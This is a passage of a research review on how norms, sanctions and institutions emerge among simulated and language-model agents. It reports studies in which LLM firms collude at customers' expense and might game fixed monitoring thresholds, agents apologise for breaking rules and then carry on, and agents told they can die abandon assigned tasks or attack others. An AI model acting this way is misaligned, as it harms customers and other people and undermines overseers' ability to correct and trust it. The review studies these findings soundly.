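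The weakness of the arrangement is that an agent loses 2 points each time it punishes. If everyone else always punishes and one agent stops, the expected penalty for a defector falls only from 171*S* to 162*S*. Defecting is then worthwhile if *S* is below 1.9% instead of 1.8%, so the norm is barely weaker, and the agent that stopped saves 2 points whenever it sees a defection. Every agent has the same incentive to stop. As more of them do, bold agents do better, and eventually everyone defects and nobody punishes.

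Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. The runs ended in three different ways, but Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

### Punishing those who don't punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. Agents now also punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. As with punishing a defector, the punished agent loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

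An agent that ignores a defection still saves 2 points, but any of 18 others may catch it (the defector doesn't take part). Its expected penalty is 18 × 9 × *S* × *V*, or 162*SV*, so punishing the defector is worthwhile when *SV* is above 2/162, or about 0.012. If every agent always punishes, a 1.3% chance of being caught by each of the others is enough.

Punishing those who don't punish defectors seems to raise the same problem, because somebody then has to punish those who don't punish the non-punishers. Axelrod's model avoids an endless chain by using one number for both kinds of vengefulness. An agent that punishes defectors also punishes those who spare them, and can't save points by doing only one. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm was unlikely to last without this link, because agents that obeyed it but left enforcement to others would do better.

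In all five of Axelrod's runs, the metanorm kept defection low for 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo got almost the same result after 100 generations in their 1,000 runs, but when they continued for up to a million generations, the norm usually collapsed.

The norm tends to fail because its success weakens the incentive to punish defectors. Once agents are timid, they defect only when others are very unlikely to see it. An agent that sees a defection and ignores it is just as unlikely to be caught, so forgiving agents keep the points they would lose by punishing. If nobody defects at all, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score and can drift downwards by chance. When a bold agent eventually appears, few other agents may still be willing to punish it.

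Galan and Izquierdo also changed details that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Random changes to traits a tenth as common | The norm collapsed much sooner and recovered less often |
| Penalty for not punishing, and the cost of imposing it, a tenth as large | The norm collapsed quickly |
| Two agents drawn at random, with the higher scorer copied | The norm collapsed quickly and almost always |
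| 10 points for defecting instead of 3 | The norm survived in almost all runs |

They considered the smaller penalty more realistic. People may grumble at a colleague who arrives late for a meeting, but they rarely grumble as much at those who don't complain about the lateness. In Axelrod's version, an agent could in theory lose 3,078 points in a round for failing to punish, compared with the 3 points it could gain by defecting.

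In the last and strangest result in the table, a greater temptation to defect made the norm safer. Bolder agents defect more often and more visibly, which gives the others more chances to catch those who don't punish, so vengefulness stays high.

Few engineers need a norm to last a million generations, and 100 might be enough. The norm's sensitivity to details is more worrying. A designer who sets up punishment among agents would have to choose the penalties and how successful behaviour spreads, and could easily choose a version in which the norm fails within the life of the system.

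### Practice at enforcement

Axelrod's agents inherit fixed traits. Later researchers trained agents that had to learn both to obey and to punish, and found that a group benefits from having violations to punish.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had agents forage for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. In some groups, the poisonous berry was taboo. Eating it left a visible mark, and other agents earned a reward for punishing a marked agent. These groups learned to avoid the poison better. Punishment gave agents an immediate penalty for a choice whose harm came much later, as inequity aversion did in Harvest.

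The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. This rule had no direct benefit, and it kept agents from good food and exposed them to more punishment. But the groups with both taboos earned more overall. Agents in these groups had more violations to punish, so they learned to punish sooner, and they began to comply once others enforced the rules reliably.

The benefit comes from practice early in training, so it isn't a reason to give experienced agents pointless rules, particularly LLM agents that already understand what a rule is. Köster and colleagues also supplied the taboos, the marks and the reward for punishing, so their experiment helps explain how agents learn to enforce a rule, but not where the rule comes from.

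Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2023) did not specify what the rule would be in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*. Their agents learned separately, but each could observe every punishment in the group and learned from them to predict which behaviour the others would disapprove of. Each agent also had a built-in motive to punish in line with the group. Norms emerged, and in some conditions these norms helped the group overcome free-riding.

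A few early punishments can grow into a shared norm, because each agent that joins in the punishing gives the others more evidence of what the group condemns. A useless norm can spread in the same way. Anagnou and Salge cite a 1992 result by the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences.

In both experiments, the designers gave agents an action for punishing others, but agents can also learn to punish without one. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, in which learning algorithms repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms kept their prices above the competitive level, though the prices they arrived at differed across 1,000 runs with identical settings. When a rival undercut them, they responded with a temporary price war. No designer wrote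 in this sanction, which sustained collusion at customers' expense.

### Sanctions among language models

Köster's and Vinitsky's agents started with no knowledge of norms, unlike the LLM agents in much of the later research. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) returned to Axelrod's metanorms game with agents that interacted in words. The agents developed metanorms, punishing others who failed to punish cheating.

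According to Anagnou and Salge, the results were different in two of ten runs where the prompts made the agents very bold and very vengeful. Almost all the agents in those two runs cheated, and those that punished cheating were themselves punished. Cheating had become normal, so punishing it went against the norm. Horiguchi and colleagues think the other agents punished the punishers because they saw them as disrupting order.

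Axelrod's model can't produce this outcome, because its agents punish only defectors and those who spare them. LLM agents decide for themselves what deserves punishment, so they might apply a norm sensibly to a case nobody foresaw, but they might also use it to punish those who uphold it. Two runs are too few to show how often this would happen, and the extreme prompts may have made it more likely.

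Models also differ in how well they use punishment. Anagnou and Salge summarise an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in which 12 copies of a model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. When the agents could spend resources to punish one another, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash punished too much and lost resources.

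### What the agents need

None of these mechanisms works from drives alone. Each also depends on what agents can remember and observe, how often they interact and whether they can punish:

| Mechanism | Memory | Observation | Repetition | Means of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cumulative reward | Own recent payoffs | Own payoffs | Many meetings with random partners | None |
| Following the majority | None | Everyone's current choice | Many chances to choose again | None |
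| Norms game | None, but successful traits spread | Some defections | Many generations of four rounds | Pay 2 to take 9 from a defector |
| Metanorms | None, but successful traits spread | Some defections and failures to punish | Many generations of four rounds | Pay 2 to take 9 from a defector or non-punisher |
| Learned taboos (Köster and colleagues) | Learning from past rewards | Marks on rule-breakers | Long training | Built in and rewarded |
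| Public sanctions (Vinitsky and colleagues) | Learning from past rewards and sanctions | Every punishment in the group | Long training | Built in, with a motive to follow the group |
| Price wars | Recent prices | Rivals' prices | Many rounds of pricing | Cutting prices |

To form a convention, agents on the shared server need little more than to see which file the others use. Agents that start each session with no memory of earlier ones could keep a log of past meetings, as long as they gave less weight to old entries.

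Sanctions require more than conventions do, because agents must also notice violations. This is difficult if the culprit doesn't report them, as in many of the takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited. The other agents would then need access to the system's own records.

Agents also need a way to punish, and most ways to punish another agent are ways to harm it. The permissions that kept agents on Cassel and colleagues' cluster from cancelling one another's jobs also removed an obvious sanction. A designer could allow milder penalties, such as refusing to lend memory or moving a rule-breaker's next job down the queue. These do less damage if the agents punish the wrong target, but they also deter less.

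Finally, the punished agent has to act as if it has something to lose. In the LLM experiments, researchers created that stake by telling agents about points or by copying the strategies that scored best. An agent at work may have no score, and a delay matters to it only if it is trying to finish on time. Anagnou and Salge warn that an LLM agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before, so they recommend judging a sanction by what the agent does next.

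## The case for designing institutions and leaving roles and norms open

An agent's apology for breaking a promise matters less if a system has recorded the promise and penalizes the agent. Designers can build such a system without deciding what the agents should promise one another. They set the rules for how agents communicate, make commitments, monitor one another and settle disputes, and leave the agents to choose their roles and develop their norms.

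On the shared server, a designer might provide a calendar for booking memory, a way to trade bookings, a complaints procedure and a log that no agent can edit. The agents would decide who plans the day, what counts as a fair share and whether long jobs should wait until night. If someone added a graphics card, the agents could book and trade time on it in the same way. Some designs fix only the order in which agents take turns and let each agent pick its own role.

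An institution can also take over work that agents have a reason to neglect. In Axelrod's norms game, punishment tended to die out because agents lost 2 points each time they punished someone. A program that applies the penalties doesn't have this disincentive.

### Proposing norms from conflicts

Someone who builds a booking calendar has already foreseen that memory will be short. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that discovers the situations in which agents will clash by detecting conflicts, such as collisions between cars, so nobody has to list those situations in advance.

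When a conflict occurs, the system goes back one step and records where each agent was and what it could have done. It then writes several candidate norms, which forbid some, all or none of the agents involved from taking the action that caused the conflict. It gives different candidates to different agents, tracks how well each norm works and lets the more successful ones spread. On the server, if two large jobs cause a crash, the candidates could make the older job wait, the newer one, both or neither.

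The main example is a junction where two cars can each go or stop. A car gets 1 for moving on safely, 0.7 for stopping safely and 0 for a collision. The left car's reward comes first:

| | Right car goes | Right car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Left car goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.7 |
| Left car stops | 0.7, 1 | 0.7, 0.7 |

The four candidate norms are never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left and always give way. To show how a norm spreads, Morales and colleagues start with half the cars never giving way and half giving way to the right.

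A car that never gives way crashes whenever it is on the left, because the car on its right goes too. When it is on the right, it gets 0.5 on average, because the other car gives way half the time. If it is on each side equally often, its overall average is 0.25. A car that gives way to the right also gets 0.5 on the right, but it gets 0.7 on the left, for an overall average of 0.6.

The average score for all cars is 0.425. Each norm's share then grows or shrinks depending on how far its score is above or below that average. The new share of cars giving way to the right is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425), or about 59%. Once every car follows this norm, no car can gain by abandoning it. The car on the left would crash if it went, and the car on the right would get 0.7 instead of 1 if it stopped.

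Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a small crossroads. The system found 64 situations that needed a norm, and the cars took an average of 54 rounds to settle on a full set. Where one car had to stop, they settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51%. Where both had to stop, as when a wreck blocked the road, they always learned to do so. In another 100 simulations, the researchers kept introducing cars with other norms, and the original set prevailed every time.

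The norms depended heavily on the reward for stopping. When it was 0, no better than a collision, the cars never gave way. When it was 0.7, their norms prevented up to 93% of collisions. When it was 1, as good as moving, every car always gave way, which prevented all collisions but stopped traffic permanently.

The method also works only for norms that serve the agents' own goals, as Morales and colleagues acknowledge. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it would spread defection. The researchers planned to add sanctions for such cases. An institution could also let agents change the payoff for defecting.

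### Four ways to make cooperation worthwhile

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared institutions of this kind among LLM agents in four social dilemmas. Two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2, so each wants to undercut the other.

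The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was prompted to maximise its own points. In the plain games, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players met new partners and saw a record of those partners' past games. The other two mechanisms were mediators and contracts, which the agents designed. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

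A contract moves points between players depending on what they do. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract transfers 2 points from a lone defector to its partner. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

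A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a published plan. For example, it could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. An agent that delegates then gets 2 if the other player also delegates, and 1 if the other player stays out and defects, the same as if it had defected itself. The agent can therefore delegate safely without trusting the other player.

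In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced worse ones:

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with records of partners' partners too | 0.23 | Not tested |
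| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The differences are surprising because Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish agents, given enough information about the past and a high enough chance of playing again. But universal defection can also persist under any of them, so even with a good institution, the agents still have to arrive at cooperation themselves.

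Reputation seems to have failed at this step. The agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests this happened because agents can read how the incentives have changed directly in a contract but have to interpret a history, and they had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting it. On the server, a log of broken promises might therefore help little unless the agents also agreed on how to respond to them.

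The scores after selection are encouraging for a platform whose users can switch to better models. They are less relevant to a platform that must accept whatever agents arrive, because the weaker models largely disappeared in the simulation. The games were also much shorter and simpler than coding work, and the institution applied its rules perfectly.

### Enforcing a rule against collusion

Sometimes the institution has to stop agents from cooperating. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a language model, chose how much of two products to make. Each product's price fell as the firms made more of it. Firms in such markets can collude by each specialising in a different product, so that neither faces much competition.

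The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the prompt told firms only to maximise profit. In the second, the prompt added a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market and applied a public set of rules and penalties. It looked for signs such as one firm dominating a product. It responded first with a warning, then with fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profits, and finally with suspension from the market. Firms could reduce their penalties by competing again for two rounds in a row. The program never changed the quantities a firm chose.

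In theory, a selfish firm has no reason to collude if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain from collusion. If colluding earns an extra $100 and firms are penalised half the time, the penalty has to be at least $200.

Collusion here runs from 0, for none, to 4, for severe:

| | No ban | Ban in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
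| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written ban had little reliable effect, much like the instruction in *ClashBench* to leave existing work alone. When GPT-5 Mini played a copy of itself, the ban coincided with more collusion, and the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

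Enforcement only partly deterred the firms. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, at least one firm broke the rules in most runs, and no run reached a score of 0. The firms also received regular notices about their status and how to recover, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

The measurements also leave room for doubt, because the program penalised specialisation and market dominance, the same two quantities used to calculate the collusion score. Firms that learned to avoid the monitored pattern while keeping prices high would appear less collusive. Profits fell, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines account for some of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

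### Reading a community's norms

The market had one rule-maker, which notified the firms of their standing. Agents that move between communities will often have to work out for themselves which rules apply. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield calls this ability normative competence. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that a person placed in any human community could work out what it allows by watching how people behave and what they punish. An AI system with a fixed list of values can't do this, however good the list is.

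In Hadfield's theory, selfish members of a group will avoid doing things that the other members reliably punish. This fails when members punish different things, as with the LLM agents that punished those who punished cheating. Human groups solve this problem with what Hadfield calls a classification institution, which labels behaviour as acceptable or punishable. It may be a habit of discussion around a fire, a council of elders or a court. It has authority because everyone expects everyone else to follow its judgments.

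Such an institution also lets a group change its rules without a period of disorder. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that develops the theory gives the example of seat belts, which drivers didn't have to wear until legislators changed the law. For this to work, people must be able to predict what the institution will decide, so it needs to be clear, stable and neutral.

Suppose a new agent joins the server and finds two files, rules.md and policy.txt, that give conflicting rules about when long jobs may run. It can find out which one the other agents enforce only by noticing that they take away a turn from anyone who breaks rules.md but do nothing to anyone who breaks policy.txt.

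In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) placed a newcomer driven by a language model among agents harvesting fruit, where one or more institutions announced what was allowed. The newcomer had an extra component that learned from the others' behaviour which institution they treated as authoritative, then took likely sanctions into account when choosing what to do. It identified that institution faster than a newcomer without the component, and was better at ignoring an institution that nobody followed. The other agents ran on hard-coded rules, so the experiment shows that a newcomer can join an existing social order, but not that language models could sustain one together.

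Competence alone doesn't make an agent trustworthy, because an agent that predicts punishment well can also tell when it will get away with something. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore separates competence from compliance, which means following the community's judgments even when nobody would punish a violation. It proposes measuring compliance by counting an agent's punishable acts, whether or not anyone responds to them.

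### Fixing a moral goal and learning the rest

Agents need a motive to comply, and designers can supply part of it and let agents learn the rest. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) surveyed ways to give agents moral values, ranging from explicit rules imposed by designers to values the agent infers from data, such as people's ratings of its answers. They argue that too few researchers work between these extremes, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Liza Tennant*.

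In their hybrid approach, designers write a moral objective as a formula that people can inspect, and the agent learns from experience how to meet it. In their later work, for example, Gemma2-2b learned to avoid a penalty for betraying a cooperative partner.

This is close to designing an institution, since a person fixes a short, readable standard and leaves the behaviour open. The standard shapes the agent during training, so it can still influence the agent when it isn't monitored. But a booking system can govern agents from any company, including those that had no moral training. The two could work together on the server. The calendar would handle reservations, and a trained reluctance to exploit a cooperative neighbour would cover behaviour the calendar can't track.

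The approach has the same problems as any written reward, and someone has to choose between moral theories. It also doesn't give an agent normative competence, because a newcomer can't learn from a formula that penalises betrayal whether to obey rules.md or policy.txt.

### Who writes the institution

Leaving norms open gives much power to whoever designs the institution. Morales and colleagues never told their cars to give way, but they could produce constant crashes or a permanent standstill by changing the reward for stopping. On a platform where several companies' agents trade, the owner could write booking rules that favour its own agents.

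The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that AI developers should not choose the people who set these standards. It proposes Model Specification Institutions, which would convene citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries whose members are chosen through democratic procedures. They would write a document of standards, produce examples for training agents, and answer questions while agents are working.

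In one of the essay's cases, an agent picks suppliers for a large shop. A local official writes to urge it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The shop's instructions mention only price, quality and reliability, so they don't help the agent decide. A retailers' association could set up an institution for the agent to consult, whose members had agreed that their agents would ignore political pressure. If the official instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent might need to ask whether a court had confirmed the accusation.

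The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that juries could answer agents' questions quickly enough. It would be excessive for four agents on one team's server, where the team can write the rules and change them quickly. It matters more where agents from many owners interact, because no single owner can speak for the rest.

### Whether agents capture it

Agents can also write their own institutions, as they did with contracts in *CoopEval*, but the more capable agents may then benefit most. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, which is possible in these games only if other players earn less. GPT-4o averaged 0.45, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous. The contracts raised the total payoff, but a company whose agent negotiated badly might have preferred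 a fixed quota.

Agents can also use an institution against outsiders. Two sellers could sign a contract under which whoever cuts its price must pay the other. The same device produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it would keep prices high at customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion for this reason. A designer therefore has to decide which agreements the institution will enforce, and so still determines some of the content of the norms.

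Some agents also try to get around the rules. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) proposes a large set of institutions for agents that meet across the internet, but accepts that deceptive agents will treat them as obstacles. Ruan therefore proposes building enforcement that withstands attack instead of assuming that agents will comply.

The market experiment used some of the available defences. The firms could not edit the rules, the program could apply only the penalties listed in the published rules, and it recorded every action in a permanent log. If a firm found a loophole, people could trace it to a particular rule and compare the next version with the old one. But the log is useful only if someone reads it, and publishing the rules also helps agents find the loopholes.

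### Whether this is hand-design at another level

A critic could say, largely correctly, that the designer has only moved from writing rules to writing the rules for making rules. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested several versions of the fines and thresholds and kept one that worked before collecting their final results. Sarkar and colleagues supplied the institutions that their newcomer had to choose from.

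Defenders can reply that a designer needs to know less to write a procedure than to specify its results. Morales and colleagues didn't have to list the 64 situations at their crossroads, and nothing in their design favoured giving way to the right over the left. *CoopEval* supplied a way to make and enforce contracts, and the models worked out the terms.

The strength of this reply depends on how much the procedure leaves open. Every norm at the crossroads came from one template, which forbids a car in a certain position from going. The cars could not have invented a traffic light or a roundabout, and if a designer had forgotten to define near misses as conflicts, the system would not have produced a norm about them. On the server, agents that can only trade bookings may find a clever way to share memory, but they can't turn the calendar into a system for sharing disk space.

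Designers could let agents amend the institution too. They would then have to keep the voting rules fixed or let agents amend those as well, and at some point a person has to keep the power to overrule the result. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay places that power with the public, since members of a democracy can reshape or replace their institutions. For the server, the team's administrator could hold it and restore last week's calendar if the agents vote to give all the memory to one of them.

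## Does the order come from the drives, or from what designers and training supplied?

A designer who gives agents primitive drives claims to supply less than one who builds in an institution. If that is true, any later order should come mainly from the drives. But it could also come from the rules of the environment or, with language models, from their earlier training.

The source of the order affects how long it will last. Order that depends on a rule in a simulation may disappear on a server without that rule, and order that depends on a model's training may change when someone upgrades the model.

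### A ruler among nine agents

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and escape it by submitting to a sovereign. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Artificial Leviathan* that language-model agents with survival motives did much the same. Their standard simulation had nine GPT-3.5 agents. Each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. An agent could farm, trade, donate or rob, and the victim of a robbery could resist or concede.

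In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually came under a single ruler. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, the agents behaved very differently once that had happened:

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
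| Trade offers that the other agent accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

But Dai and colleagues built submission into the simulation. They defined conceding to a robber as a permanent contract that made the robber the victim's superior. The superior could take any of the subordinate's food or land, and in return was supposed to protect it from others. The subordinate could never resist its superior or leave for another one. If the superior conceded to another agent, all its subordinates went with it.

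Under these rules, the number of independent agents could only fall. It started at nine and dropped by one each time an independent agent conceded, so eight concessions produced one ruler. If D rules E and then concedes to A, E gets a new ruler without deciding anything. Agents that tossed a coin to decide whether to concede would also end up with a single ruler, as long as independent agents kept robbing one another, so the appearance of a ruler is not evidence that the agents wanted peace.

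The same rules explain part of the fall in robbery, because subordinates couldn't rob or resist the ruler, and the ruler gained no fame by robbing them. Trade grew because agents made more offers, but they were no readier to accept them. They accepted about a third of offers before there was a ruler and slightly less than that afterwards.

The prompts did much to cause even the initial war. Farming 10 units of land produced 5 units of food on average, enough for five days, so hunger can't explain why robbery was so common. But Dai and colleagues told the agents that glory mattered more than self-preservation, that successful robbery would often raise their social position while farming wouldn't, and that no ethical considerations restrained them. The prompts also used Hobbes's own vocabulary, including "commonwealth" and "violent death", so a model trained on summaries of Hobbes might have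 recognised the story.

The agents still decided whom to rob, when to farm or trade, and whether to concede, and these decisions affected who ruled and how soon. The prompt advised them to concede only after losing repeatedly to the same robber, so they had to remember their losses to follow this advice. When their memory covered just one day, a single ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge, and didn't always emerge. When the researchers restricted the model to its most probable responses, the agents only robbed and resisted. Submission was therefore not automatic, even though the rules made it irreversible.

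The drives seem to have mattered little. Dai and colleagues varied the aggressiveness and covetousness values in the prompts and found only weak correlations with what happened. They took this as a sign that the result was robust. The weak correlations also suggest that the rules, rather than those drives, determined how the society turned out.

### Worlds without a built-in ruler

A simulation can avoid this problem by leaving submission out of its rules. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents live on a grid, gather food for energy, and die when their energy runs out or their fixed lifespan ends. They can give energy to neighbours or take it from them, reproduce, and write notes that remain after they die. The designers also gave each agent personality traits, which its offspring inherit with small changes.

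In one run, an agent wrote a note ordering all agents to report to a "command hub" and threatening those that refused. In later notes, agents declared independence and called such mandates outdated, and another note renewed the threats. The environment did not enforce these orders, so any authority they had depended on how other agents responded. This exchange is therefore better evidence that agents create politics than a contract that nobody can leave.

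But here too, the agents didn't start with drives alone. At the first step, one introduced itself by saying it was there "to explore and cooperate". It hadn't yet had any dealings that could teach it cooperation was useful, so the greeting came from the prompt or the model. The researchers also used a language model to analyse the logs, and such a model may too readily classify a few notes as government.

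Language models may even have a survival drive without designers programming one. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Masumori and Ikegami (2025), set in a world like Sugarscape, where agents were told only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. The agents reproduced without being told to. When a task required crossing a lethal zone, many abandoned the task, and only 33% of GPT-4o agents complied. Under extreme scarcity, agents using the strongest models attacked other agents at rates above 80%.

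Anagnou and Salge suggest that these agents avoided death because it has negative associations in the text used to train them. They call this an emulated stake, meaning the agent acts as though something matters to it because of patterns it learned in training. A language model given one drive may therefore also act on others that its designer didn't choose.

### The same game, different societies

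Changing the model while keeping the rules constant shows how much training contributes. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, did this with a donor game. Twelve agents each start with 10 units. They meet in pairs for 12 rounds, taking turns as donor and recipient, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. Agents finish with 10 units each if nobody gives anything, and with an average of more than 30,000 if every donor gives everything.

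The researchers arranged the pairings so that a recipient could not later repay its donor directly. But a donor could see how the recipient had recently treated others, so generosity might still benefit the donor through its reputation. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

Cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o, while groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. The Claude agents' strategies also became more elaborate. Some accounted for how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others, which helps a donor tell selfishness from justified punishment.

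Every agent had the same goal, to finish with as many units as possible, and knew that the best half would survive, so the stated drive can't explain why the societies differed. The models' training is the most likely explanation, but it wasn't the only influence, because groups of the same model also had different outcomes.

Natural selection among strategies could explain the rise in cooperation, but Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that the way strategies are passed on could also explain it. Each generation rewrites the strategies it reads, and a model may drift towards the kind of strategy it tends to write, even if that strategy earns nothing extra. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for this drift, although in a different task.

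Researchers had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems. The copies differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt replaced its own. In one market, wrong answers cost money. In another, agents paid for every token, or piece of a word, that they wrote. In a neutral condition, no agent paid anything, and the researchers removed agents at random.

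| Condition | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% |
| Writing costs money | 37% | 10% |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that wrote less also worked less carefully. The agents' motives don't explain this, since the agents had no memory or feedback and never learned the payment rule.

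The rise of 29 percentage points in the neutral condition was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market that punished errors. Without this comparison, a researcher might credit all of the improvement to the market. Vallinder and Hughes had no such comparison for the donor game, so some of the cooperation among the Claude agents may have come from rewriting alone.

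Other research also suggests that it is hard to predict how a society of agents will behave from its stated goal. According to Anagnou and Salge, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated much less than some ordinary language models in a game about contributing to a shared fund.

### Do the agents have anything at stake?

If training explains so much, language-model agents may only be imitating people who had something to lose. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that such imitation makes the agents unsuitable for studying how cooperation arises.

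Their argument starts from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise, as happened in chess. But both kinds of chess program were designed to choose good moves, whereas a language model is trained to predict text, which is a different task from the one earlier simulated agents performed, not a better way of doing it.

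Downes and colleagues call language-model agents "predictors, not parties" for two reasons. Someone who predicts how a bargain will end has nothing to gain or lose from the outcome. Text is also a poor guide to how payoffs depend on choices, because it records what people did but seldom what they would have received if they had acted otherwise.

They don't deny that such agents can produce conventions or spread ideas, because neither requires an agent to care about the result. Their criticism concerns cooperation, bargaining, sanctions and the formation of norms, where an agent must be able to gain by acting against the group. They cite a study of Llama-3-8B as evidence that the agents' cooperativeness comes from text. The model was more likely to cooperate against its own incentives before its developers trained it to follow instructions than afterwards. That study covers only one pair of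 models and one game.

Downes and colleagues also ran a pilot with 540 agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew on a shared stock of materials for eight periods, and each agent could take up to 36 units per period. The pilot had three conditions. In the first, the agents read about payoffs that had no later effect. In the second, they read only the story. In the third, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units and lost 20 per period, and the researchers removed it if the reserve ran out. An agent would lose 160 units over eight periods, 110 more than its starting reserve, so it had to take at least 13.75 units per period on average to last.

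Afterwards, the surviving agents stated how much they would take for each amount the others might take. If the others took little, Llama agents without a reserve planned to take 30 units or more, while those with one planned to take about 18, just above what they needed to survive. The reserve had a similar effect on the Nova agents' plans, but not on the Claude agents'.

No agent planned to take the maximum regardless of what the others did. In a comparable human experiment that used a different game, about 30% of people were free riders. The 47 agents that ran out of reserves could not state a plan, but they had been taking too little, so they are unlikely to have included a greedy minority.

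However, Downes and colleagues admit that the environment contained no real dilemma. Agents always received what they asked for, even if the stock was too small. An empty stock refilled to 30 units, so the collapse described in the rules could never happen. An agent could have taken 20 units every period, kept its whole reserve and harmed nobody. Since no agent could free-ride at the others' expense, the absence of free riders is weak evidence that the agents lacked interests.

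The insolvencies are more puzzling, because these agents failed to take enough to survive when taking more would not have harmed the others. Downes and colleagues think the agents may have been acting out a familiar story about restraint and ignoring their own payoffs. But an agent that cared about the result and believed the stock could collapse might also have held back. The pilot's results don't show whether the agents were predicting how such a story would go or cared about the result but had been misled about the risk.

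One result could support either side. In the last period, Claude agents without a reserve took 17.7 more units than in the middle of the game. Downes and colleagues interpret this as a script that stops applying when there are no later periods to protect, but a selfish agent in a repeated game would also take more at the end.

They propose training agents on the consequences of their own choices, in games where the agents' interests partly conflict, to see whether a human-like mix of cooperators, free riders and punishers appears. Such agents would have a stronger claim to having something at stake, but they wouldn't necessarily cooperate. The homeostatic agents that learned by relieving their own hunger still needed a social term before they would share food.

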